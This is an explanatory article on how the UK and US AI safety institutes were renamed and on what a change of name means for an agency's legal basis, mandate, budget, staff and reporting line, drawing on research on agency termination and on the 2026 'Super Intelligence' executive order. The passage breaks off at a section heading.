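# Renaming government AI safety institutes and the continuity of their mandates

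## AI safety institutes and the names they have carried

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government convened the summit to discuss the dangers of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Japan followed in February 2024, Canada and South Korea in November 2024, and Australia a year later. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul agreed to link the institutes in an international network. Most of the institutes are small. Japan's employs about 23 people, and Canada's has C$50 million to spend over five years.

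Both founding institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then, in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "AI safety institute" is still the usual term for such bodies. Because the names keep changing, it is simplest to call these two "the UK institute" and "the US institute".

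### Testing a model before release

A company usually finishes training a model some time before releasing it to the public, and pre-deployment testing happens in between. The developer gives government evaluators access to the model, and they set it tasks that would expose a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or helping a novice past the hard steps in making a pathogen. They report their findings to the developer and often to other parts of government. The developer can fix problems before launch and still decides whether to release the model. The UK institute, for instance, reportedly found several weaknesses in one model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before the model came out.

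Commercial models have safeguards, meaning training and filters that make them refuse harmful requests. If a model only refuses, an evaluator learns little about what it could do for a user who got around the safeguards. Developers therefore often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute. By that date the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

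One common measure is "uplift", how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. NIST's draft guide to experiments that measure it, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), went out for public comment in November 2026. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI. The British and American institutes have also worked together. NIST's running list of CAISI's output includes a joint pre-deployment test from when both bodies had "Safety" in their names, and another joint exercise by the AI Security Institute and CAISI.

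### Why the institutes need consent

Car safety in the United States works differently from AI safety, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. An unreleased AI model is kept on its developer's computers, and neither the UK nor the US institute has the legal power to demand access to it. Both rely on voluntary agreements with companies to test their models. The US institute announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and the UK institute has them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

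Developers can be slow to consent to government testing. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, many had still not given government testers pre-release access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to settle on common rules and procedures.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Developers can decline without penalty. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

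When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it run, an institute can test the model without the developer's consent because anyone can download it. This allowed the US institute to assess Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without first reaching agreements with their developers. The European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network as the institutes, can also compel developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Act lets it request documents, run its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

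### The names and their dates

The UK institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. It changed its name once within months, then became the AI Safety Institute under the same leader, Ian Hogarth. The table lists the names in order for both countries.

| Country | Name | In use from | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
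| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | Later in 2023, before November | The same department |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | The same department |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | The same department until July 2026, then the centre of government |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 | NIST |
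| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Early October 2026 | NIST |

On 29 May 2025, the administration was preparing to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to two people who spoke to Axios for *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the body with largely the same responsibilities. Within a week, in June, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced a different name, without "safety" in it, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

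The latest change is harder to date. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new term as its title and was last edited the day after the order. By 12 October the press was routinely using the centre's new name, for example in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The news items on the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still include an assessment under the old name, "CAISI".

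Singapore's institute has kept the word "safety." In May 2024, the government designated the Digital Trust Centre, which had existed since June 2022, as the country's AI safety institute.

### Statutes, orders and announcements

Governments create and rename public bodies through several kinds of official act, which differ in how much they can do and who can reverse them.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, a bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress approve it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. In the United Kingdom, a statute is an Act of Parliament. A statute binds the government until the legislature amends or repeals it, so a body established by statute is comparatively hard to abolish or redirect.

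An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it has force only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it. The White House's June 2026 order on early access to models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is a typical example. It opens by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" and cites no particular Act there. An executive order also cannot change a statute. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the "Super Intelligence" order applies to non-statutory documents. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey observes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Her readers, privacy professionals,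 have to work with both vocabularies.

A British minister can set up or rename a unit inside a government department by announcement, because such a unit generally has no legal existence apart from the department. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK institute this way at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, citing a focus on risks to security.

In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as part of a wider reorganisation, which the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. The institute kept its name but moved to a new parent body. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* and MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) identify that body as the Cabinet Office, which MLex describes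 as a ministerial department supporting the prime minister's work. Other accounts place the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body created in the same reorganisation.

The American counterpart of a secretary of state in this sense is a department head such as the Secretary of Commerce, not the US Secretary of State, who runs foreign policy. Departments contain agencies, which contain laboratories, offices and centres. The US institute is a centre within NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. An Act of Congress provides NIST's legal basis. The institute began in 2023 as an executive decision, within days of President Biden's executive order on AI, and had no statute of its own. The UK institute also began without its own statute.

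Funding is decided separately. In the United States, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme and usually sets a spending level for it, while an appropriation is a law that supplies the funds, normally for one year at a time. Congress can authorise a programme and then give it less than the stated amount, or nothing. It can also fund an activity that no statute has established by name, as it did in March 2024, when it provided $10 million for the US institute. In Britain, Parliament votes money to departments each year, and ministers divide most of it among the units beneath them.

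Lawyers call it codification when a legislature writes into statute a body that previously existed only by executive decision. A codifying statute can fix the body's name, set out its duties or authorise its budget, and a bill may do any one of these without the others.

### What a new name might change

A renaming, strictly, changes a body's title but leaves its tasks, powers, money and staff as they were. A restructuring changes a body's tasks, reporting line or parent organisation, with or without a new title; the British move of July 2026 was a restructuring. In a replacement, the government abolishes one body and creates another in the same field. Officials do not always observe these distinctions. Lutnick spoke in June 2025 of plans to "reform" the US institute, NIST (2025) referred to "transforming" it, and a later NIST page describes it as "re-established". Yet the Commerce Department's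 statement also specified that the centre would continue to operate within NIST.

Such cases are easier to sort if each possible effect of a new name is considered separately. One possible effect is a change in legal authority, meaning what a body may do and what it can require of others. This authority comes from the statute, order or ministerial decision behind the body. For an AI safety institute, the practical test is whether it can require access to a model.

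An institute's mandate is the set of tasks its government has formally assigned it. Its work can differ from its mandate, because it may neglect an assigned task for lack of staff or continue research that the mandate no longer mentions. A comparison of the institute under successive names therefore needs to cover what its staff did as well as its official texts.

Money here means both the amount and how secure it is, since a body funded by yearly appropriations can lose in one budget what it gained in the last. The US institute's allocation was still $10 million a year in November 2026, ABC News reported, though the institute had been renamed twice since Congress first provided that amount.

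Independence is the hardest of the four to observe. An institute may lack independence from the politicians above it, who may choose its director or decide whether its findings are published. It may also lack independence from the companies it examines. This is a constant problem under the voluntary agreements, because a developer that dislikes the results can decline to supply its next model. Reporting lines can also change while the name stays the same. The Reuters story of October 2026, for example, was about a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House.

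Whether a new name wins political support is a separate question because it depends on people outside the institute: the legislators who fund it, the ministers who might otherwise close it and the companies whose consent it needs. Support could grow even if all four of the institute's attributes stayed the same. The effect of a new name is also hard to measure because governments seldom change a name and nothing else. In June 2025 the Commerce Department announced the US institute's new name, listed its tasks and criticised earlier policy in a single statement, so people who became more supportive of the centre afterwards may have been responding to any of the three.

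## When a renamed agency is still the same agency

Real cases often mix renaming, restructuring and replacement. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress set out to close science agencies in the US Interior Department. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) describes how Congress refused to fund the Bureau of Mines and dismantled it within three months, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs. The National Biological Service also ceased to exist as a separate agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

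An agency can also keep its name and lose part of its job. In Britain, the government elected in 2010 considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, but instead kept it and moved food labelling and authenticity checks to ministers' departments. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) notes that the National Audit Office linked those reforms to the later scandal over horse meat in ready meals sold as beef.

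Hogwood and Peters (1982), in *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, argued that most policy terminations lead to "policy succession", in which a new policy replaces an old one. Greenwood (1997), in *The succession of policy termination*, argued that scholars had made so little use of the idea of termination partly because it is difficult to distinguish from succession.

### How researchers decide that an agency has ended

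Political scientists have studied how long agencies last since the 1970s, and their results differ widely, partly because they disagree about what counts as the end of an agency. Herbert Kaufman began the debate with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports that 27 of Kaufman's 421 agencies had ended. Boin and colleagues report that 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973. The two figures are consistent if about 180 of the 421 agencies already existed in 1923 and the rest came later.

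Kaufman recorded a death only when the boundary around an agency's group of people had disappeared, so he counted a renamed agency as still alive. He admitted that his sample also favoured survivors. It covered only executive departments, and an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960 would not appear in it.

Lewis avoided that gap by starting from the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of defunct agencies. He followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government had abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and function had all changed, even when some of the staff and work carried on. He counted it as surviving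 if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body.

The case of the National Archives shows how much such a rule matters. In 1949 the government moved this independent agency into the General Services Administration, renamed it the National Archives and Records Service and gave it new responsibilities for federal records. Lewis treats the result as a new agency. Boin and colleagues, who studied bodies founded during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, treat it as the old one because Wayne Grover still ran it, in the same building and with the same staff. Yet Lewis did not count the Social Security Administration as new when it became independent in 1994 and, like the archives, took on some new responsibilities, because its name stayed the same.

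Greasley and Hanretty go furthest in the other direction and count a change of name alone as the end of an agency. They studied British arm's-length bodies, which ministers set up partly to convince investors and the public that decisions will be steady, fair or expert. In their view, an agency earns this trust under a particular name, and renaming it "is to wipe away these embedded beliefs and start again". They looked for each body in annual government directories, marked it as ended if it was missing from two consecutive editions, and then checked the parliamentary record and news archives. Their rule suits a study of credibility, but they assume, without testing it, that a new name destroys a reputation.

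Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) took a narrower view in *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, a study of US independent agencies. They counted an agency as ended when the directory listed it as abolished with no sign of continuity, or when the agency split, merged or was absorbed into another office. The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Agencies covered | Share that ended | Does a new name alone count as an end? |
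|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman (1976) | 421 US agencies, observed in 1923 and 1973 | 15% of those that existed in 1923 | No |
| Lewis (2002) | 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 59% by 1997 | No |
| Boin and colleagues (2010) | 63 US agencies created 1933–1936 | 75% by 2007 | No |
| Boin and colleagues (2016) | 142 US independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 52% by 2011 | No |
| Greasley and Hanretty (2016) | 723 UK arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 58% by 2008 | Yes |

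These shares cover different lengths of time. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies, divided the share of agencies that ended by the number of years where possible, and ranked the studies by how broadly each defined an agency's death. The study with the strictest definition had a rate of 0.4% a year, and the one with the loosest had 3.1%. Greasley and Hanretty's rate was 2.5%, and Lewis's was 1.2%. The ranking cannot isolate the effect of the definition, because the studies also differ in country and type of agency. The 3.1% comes from a British study by Oliver James and colleagues, who did not count a change of name as an end.

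A single set of agencies gives a fairer comparison. Of the 142 independent agencies in the 2016 study, 74 (52%) had ended. The study also compared each agency's stated purposes from one year's directory to the next, and found that 100 agencies changed their mission at least once. If any change of mission counted as an end, at least 70% of the agencies would have ended, even though what happened to them would be the same.

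Since April 2023, the UK AI institute has taken a new name three times and the US institute twice. These changes count as five endings under Greasley and Hanretty's rule but none under Lewis's, because the US institute has stayed inside NIST throughout and the UK institute kept its name when it moved to a new parent body in July 2026.

Kuipers and colleagues trace the disagreement to what researchers want to explain. Those who study political control treat every intervention by a minister as worth recording. In 1998, for example, the Dutch government changed "security" to "control" in the name of its air traffic agency. The reviewers read this as a sign that the work had become more international, although the agency itself continued. Researchers who study an organisation's own history tend to record an end only when it disbands.

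The reviewers propose that researchers stop describing agencies as living or dying and record each "transition" separately, whether it is a new name, a new parent, a loss of legal autonomy, a merger, or an abolition. Anyone who considers name changes trivial can then exclude them. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement*, tested a version of this idea on 483 Dutch agencies founded between 1945 and 2012, using a competing-risks model, which estimates the chance of each possible outcome separately. The study found that different transitions had different causes, so research that puts renamings and abolitions in one category may explain neither well.

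It is less clear whether small changes protect an agency. Kuipers and colleagues suggest that a series of them could save an agency from abolition or precede a deeper reorganisation. The 2016 study found no general effect of mission change on survival, but agencies that rewrote their mission in the year before Congress changed the law governing them were more than seven times as likely to end. This estimate rests on roughly 50 instances in nearly 4,900 agency-years, and an agency already in trouble may be more inclined to rewrite its mission, so it would be rash to treat the link as causal.

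Other risk factors are better established, at least in the United States. In Lewis's data, an agency faced a 67% higher risk of termination when the president came from a different party than the president in office at its creation. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that a change of governing party made no difference. Lewis also found that agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to end as those founded by executive action. Kaufman had found no such difference, and later studies have found either some protection from a statute or no effect. The US institute had both disadvantages when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, since it was created under Joe Biden and had no statute of its own. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians close agencies only after learning how they perform, and finds that the risk peaks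 about five years after an agency's creation. The US institute reaches that age in November 2028.

### Six parts of continuity

Comparing a renamed body before and after the change in six respects is more useful than judging it simply "same" or "different", which leaves out most of what a reader would want to know.

| Part | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does the body rest on the same statute, order or ministerial decision? | The legal texts, with any amendment or repeal |
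| Assigned tasks | Has the government added or removed duties? | Statutes, orders and mission statements, compared item by item |
| Budget | Does it have as much money, from the same source? | Appropriations and spending accounts over several years |
| Staff and leadership | Do the same people work there and run it? | Headcounts, appointments and departures |
| Reporting line | Does its head answer to the same official? | Organisation charts and the order or law that sets the line |
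| Published output | Does it issue the same kinds of work, at a similar rate? | Dated lists of its reports, tests and guidance |

These parts can change separately because different people control them. In the United States, Congress writes the statutes and provides the money, while the president or a department head can change whom an agency reports to or issue new instructions. Staff decide whether to stay. The Bureau of Mines closed because Congress stopped funding it. In 1949 the National Archives changed its parent agency and some of its duties but kept its staff.

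An agency's legal basis is usually the easiest part of its continuity to check, because governments publish the documents, but it has the least to do with daily work. An agency may have no staff even though its statute is unchanged, or may operate for years without ever having had one.

The wording of one announcement is weak evidence of whether an agency's assigned tasks have changed, since officials who rename a body have an interest in describing the change as either modest or dramatic. A comparison over several years is better. Boin and colleagues did this with the annual directory, counting each purpose that an agency added to its entry or removed from it. Thirteen agencies changed their mission at least 20 times, so new tasks under an old name are not unusual. The researchers also warn that a mission statement may mask what an organisation really does.

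An agency's publications are partial evidence of whether it still does the same work after a renaming, because they show work it has finished. But reports take months to prepare, so one that appears after the renaming may have been started before it. Some of an AI safety institute's work is also confidential. If evaluators test a model in a classified setting, a short list of publications does not show that testing has slowed.

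Budgets and headcounts can also mislead. A budget can stay flat while the people it pays for change entirely, and an agency can lose its most experienced staff and refill their posts within a year, leaving its headcount unchanged. The names and dates of departures therefore matter as well as the totals. A new director is easier to notice than staff turnover but proves little, because directors also leave agencies that haven't been renamed.

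An agency's reporting line can change without the agency gaining duties or losing money, and the effect may appear only when one of its findings embarrasses someone. The formal reporting line is on record, but it is harder to establish how often the superior intervenes, which may require testimony from people who worked at the agency.

The six parts can't sensibly be added into a single score. A company that wants to know whether its old testing agreement still holds needs the legal documents. A scientist who relied on an agency's test methods cares more about its staff and output, and may have lost a useful institution even if the agency is fully continuous in law.

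### The US Digital Service becomes the US DOGE Service

The Obama administration founded the US Digital Service in 2014 to improve and simplify the government's digital services. On 20 January 2025, President Trump renamed it the United States DOGE Service, after his "Department of Government Efficiency", which was not a cabinet department despite its name. The service kept the initials USDS (ExecutiveGov, 2025) and remained in the Executive Office of the President, the offices that directly support the president.

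Trump's order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), renamed and restructured an existing service. It also set up a "U.S. DOGE Service Temporary Organization" to pursue an 18-month agenda and required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four employees.

The renamed service's legal basis was still executive action, now under a new order, and it had no expiry date. The temporary organisation was also based on section 3161 of title 5 of the US Code, which covers such bodies, and was due to expire on 4 July 2026. Under the order, the end of the temporary organisation would not terminate the rest of the arrangement.

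The service's tasks make the case difficult. The January order's stated purpose was "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity". It called for better software and for agency systems that work together, which is close to what the old service did. But it also required agency heads to give the service "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed, and it overrode earlier executive orders that might prevent this.

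The wider purpose became clearer the next month, when the White House issued a second order. *Implementing The President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025) promised "a critical transformation of the Federal bureaucracy" by eliminating "waste, bloat, and insularity", and it involved the leaders of the DOGE teams that Trump had placed in the agencies in January. Reshaping the workforce is a different job from simplifying government websites, so the service's assigned tasks changed substantially. Some of the evidence for that change is outside the document that renamed the service.

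The service's reporting line changed less than its purpose. It had belonged to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office. Under the January order, it kept broadly the same place in government but gained a more direct line to the president's closest staff, because a USDS Administrator, who also headed the temporary organisation, reports to the White House chief of staff.

The order neither dismissed the existing engineers nor guaranteed their jobs, so only personnel records can show how many stayed. Each of the new teams it described would typically have a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer, a mix better suited to reviewing staffing than to building software. These teams belonged to their own agencies, but their leaders had to coordinate with the service, so a headcount of the service alone would miss many of the people doing its work.

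The same difficulty affects the budget. The January order set no sum and made everything subject to "the availability of appropriations", because a president cannot supply money by renaming an office. A fair comparison would include the service's spending before and after January 2025 and what the agencies spent on their teams. Published output should be compared too, using the digital projects the service reported before the change and whatever it released afterwards, although the order created no duty to publish anything.

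The survival studies' rules would handle this case badly. Greasley and Hanretty's rule would record an end on 20 January 2025, which would at least signal a change, but it would record the same end if Trump had changed only the agency's name. Lewis's rule counts an agency as ended only if its location changes as well as its name and function. In the coding that Boin and colleagues took over from him, location means closeness to the president on a five-point scale, and every agency in the Executive Office gets the same score. The Digital Service would therefore count as surviving unchanged, despite its new name and purpose.

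## Who can rename an agency, and what the law treats as changed

President Trump could rename the US Digital Service on his first day back in office because no statute had created it. He could not have renamed NIST or the Department of Defense, because Congress chose those names. A president who wants a different name for such an agency must either persuade Congress to change it or use another name alongside it. Trump began using a second name for the Department of Defense in September 2025, and a year later he did something similar with the term "artificial intelligence".

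### Names that Congress chose and names that officials chose

A statute that sets up an agency normally gives it a name, a head and duties. For example, section 111 of title 10 of the US Code makes the Department of Defense an executive department, and many other provisions give powers to the department or its secretary by name. When the executive branch renames such an agency, the statutes do not change, so its legal name stays the same.

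Congress used to give presidents some of this power through a series of reorganisation acts. A president could send Congress a plan for rearranging agencies, and for most of the time these acts were in force, the plan took effect unless Congress objected. Section 904 of title 5, which is still in the US Code, lets such a plan change an agency's name and the title of its head. Congress would have had little need to grant that power if presidents already had it. The authority lapsed at the end of 1984, and Barack Obama asked Congress to restore it in 2012 without success.

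Many government bodies have no statute of their own. Department heads set up offices and centres to carry out duties that Congress gave to the department as a whole. The secretary of commerce can do this partly because a 1950 reorganisation plan moved nearly all the functions of the department's agencies and officers to the secretary, who can delegate them. A centre inside NIST therefore does work that the law assigns to someone above it, and its name has no legal role. This is why Secretary Lutnick could rename the US institute in a press statement, and why the administration could rename it again 16 months later.

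Some cases fall in between, because Congress often mentions units it did not create. The deputy secretary of defense created the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by memorandum in December 2021, but later defence acts assign tasks to its head by title. The Pentagon can rename the office, but in law those tasks would still belong to an official with "artificial intelligence" in the job title.

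The US institute could end up in the same position. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, has a section headed "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". The centre stopped using that name about four months later.

### Reference clauses and savings clauses

When Congress renames an agency, the old name remains in other statutes, regulations and contracts. Legislators usually write a reference clause, which makes every mention of the old name count as a mention of the new one. Amending each mention separately would require a long list of changes, and they would probably miss some.

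In 2004 Congress renamed its audit agency from the General Accounting Office to the Government Accountability Office. Under the reference clause, people must read the old name as the new one in laws, rules, certificates, instructions and other official papers then in force. The agency kept its initials, duties and head, so this is about as close as a real case comes to a pure renaming. A reference clause doesn't change the text itself, so someone who looks up an older law may still find the old name.

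A savings clause, by contrast, keeps earlier legal acts in force when powers move from one body to another. Suppose Congress transfers a grant programme between departments. A grant recipient could argue that the old department's rules had lapsed with its authority, or a defendant could ask a court to dismiss a case because the agency that brought it no longer ran the programme. A typical savings clause rules out both arguments by keeping existing rules, grants, contracts and licences in effect until someone with the proper authority changes them, and by letting pending lawsuits continue with the new agency in place of the old.

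The Department of Education Organization Act of 1979 contains both a savings clause and a reference clause. It created the Department of Education, with its own secretary, and gave it programmes from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The savings clause protected the rules and contracts that came with those programmes. The Act also renamed the older department, which kept its health programmes, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the reference clause made existing references to the old name apply to the renamed department.

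Neither device protects an agency from a deliberate change of policy. A savings clause preserves a rule only until an authorised official replaces it through the ordinary procedure, which could happen soon afterwards. It also does not guarantee anyone's job or next year's budget.

If an agency is renamed without any transfer of powers, a savings clause is mostly a precaution, because the body that signed the contracts still exists. Federal procurement rules make the same distinction for private contractors. A company that has changed only its name signs a short change-of-name agreement with the government, whereas a company that has taken over another's contracts needs a novation, in which the government accepts it as the new party. By the same logic, an AI company's testing agreement with the US institute should remain in force when the institute is renamed.

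### From the National Bureau of Standards to NIST

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 to keep the country's standards of measurement and calibrate instruments against them. In August 1988, when many in Congress feared that American manufacturers were losing ground to foreign competitors, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act turned the bureau into the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In one sentence of the act's statement of purpose, Congress set out to "rename" the bureau and to "modernize and restructure" it while "maintaining its traditional function" as the national measurement laboratory.

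The parts of the act are easy to separate.

| Part of the 1988 act | Effect | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New title in the founding statute | The bureau became NIST | Name |
| Reference clause | Mentions of the bureau in other federal laws now meant NIST | Name |
| Measurement duties | NIST kept custody of the national standards of measurement | None |
| Regional manufacturing centres | NIST would help smaller manufacturers adopt new technology | New task |
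| Advanced Technology Program | NIST could share the cost of companies' risky research | New task |

Congress could have added the two programmes without changing the name, and the National Bureau of Standards would still have been able to fund companies' research. If Congress had only renamed it NIST, it would have remained a measurement laboratory. Manufacturers could see from the word "Technology" in the new name what Congress now wanted from the laboratory, but the authority to pay for their research came from the sections on the programmes.

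Congress amended the 1901 statute rather than repealing it, and the bureau's director, Ernest Ambler, stayed on to run NIST. The laboratories in Maryland and Colorado also continued operating. Read alone, the amended founding section could suggest that no such laboratory had existed before, because it "established" a laboratory "to be known as" NIST.

In October 1988, Congress passed a different law that created a Technology Administration within the Department of Commerce and put NIST under it. Congress abolished the Technology Administration in 2007. NIST kept its name through both changes.

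### What Executive Order 14434 changes

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It renames a technology rather than an agency, but raises the same legal problem because Congress has written "artificial intelligence" into many statutes.

The order changes "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in the executive branch's official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of how the government has carried out the order, also quotes a sentence from it under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". Agencies have no deadline for switching, so an official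 web page that still used "AI" in October did not breach the order.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence" in *15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)*, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. This definition covers film recommendation programs as well as the most capable models, so the term "SI" in a federal document does not indicate how capable a system is. Technology companies normally use "superintelligence", as one word, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella notes.

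Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the words "artificial intelligence" unless Congress or an agency amends them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client note *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order lets existing documents stay as they are, which is roughly what a savings clause does. It has no true reference clause, because a president cannot instruct courts to read a new term into an Act of Congress. Trump instead tied the new term to the old statute, so the two terms have the same scope for as long as the statute stands.

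The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a fact sheet from the same day, went further than the order required. Inside the Suits found that it used the new term for earlier policies, referring to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies". The fact sheet did not change the title of "America's AI Action Plan".

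The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation for Congress with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. According to Dickey, the draft was also to address possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and Kratsios was to recommend any further executive action. Wiley Rein expects the relevant laws to include the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the provisions that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

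The effect would depend largely on how Kratsios drafted the definition. If Congress replaced the term but kept the present definition, the laws would cover the same systems. A definition closer to the industry's could exclude ordinary software from programmes and duties that now apply to it, which would alter agencies' mandates.

The 60 days ran out on 28 November 2026, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. The order asked for the draft to go to the president, who has no duty to publish it or pass it to Congress. On 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition of the term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, had predicted on 1 December that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence.

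### How agencies applied the order

NIST responded within days. By 2 October it had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to use the new term, Wiley Rein reported. The White House was slower to update its website. On 2 October, its home page menu included "Lead the World in AI", and AI.gov, the administration's site for its AI policy, used "AI" 45 times and did not mention Super Intelligence, according to the Inside the Suits log. By 29 October the menu item read "Lead the World in SI" and AI.gov was titled "SI.gov", although the menu still had one "AI.Gov" link.

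*State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on 20 October that a detailed internal cable told staff to apply the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but to preserve legal language and historical records. This is a workable reading of the order, and it means that an official can write "SI" in an email and "AI" in a document that cites a statute on the same day. Giella found that the department's web page for Pax Silica, a programme on the AI supply chain, also mixes the terms, describing the programme as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then using "AI" four times further down.

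Senior officials at NASA pressed staff to move faster. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and recordings of meetings to describe changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, and concern among employees. The administrator in the title is Jared Isaacman. The order contains no date for the switch, so the urgency came from inside the agency.

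The Pentagon's choice is more awkward because the old term is in the title of its AI office. Under the State Department's approach, the Pentagon could use a new title in speeches and emails but keep the old one wherever a defence act uses it. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), some experts describe the new term as more aspirational than accurate.

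Project names cause a similar difficulty. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had the old term, "AI", in their names. One of them, the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization, takes part of its acronym, MAESTRO, from that term.

Giella judged that officials had mostly complied by early December. Some complied in speech as well as in writing. On 13 November, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might have caused a failure that grounded flights nationwide. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

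The order binds nobody outside the executive branch. The day after Trump signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government preferred. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", and on 27 October he promised to ban the term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". He did not say what legal instrument he would use, and an executive order could not impose the ban on Congress or a state.

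### The Department of War

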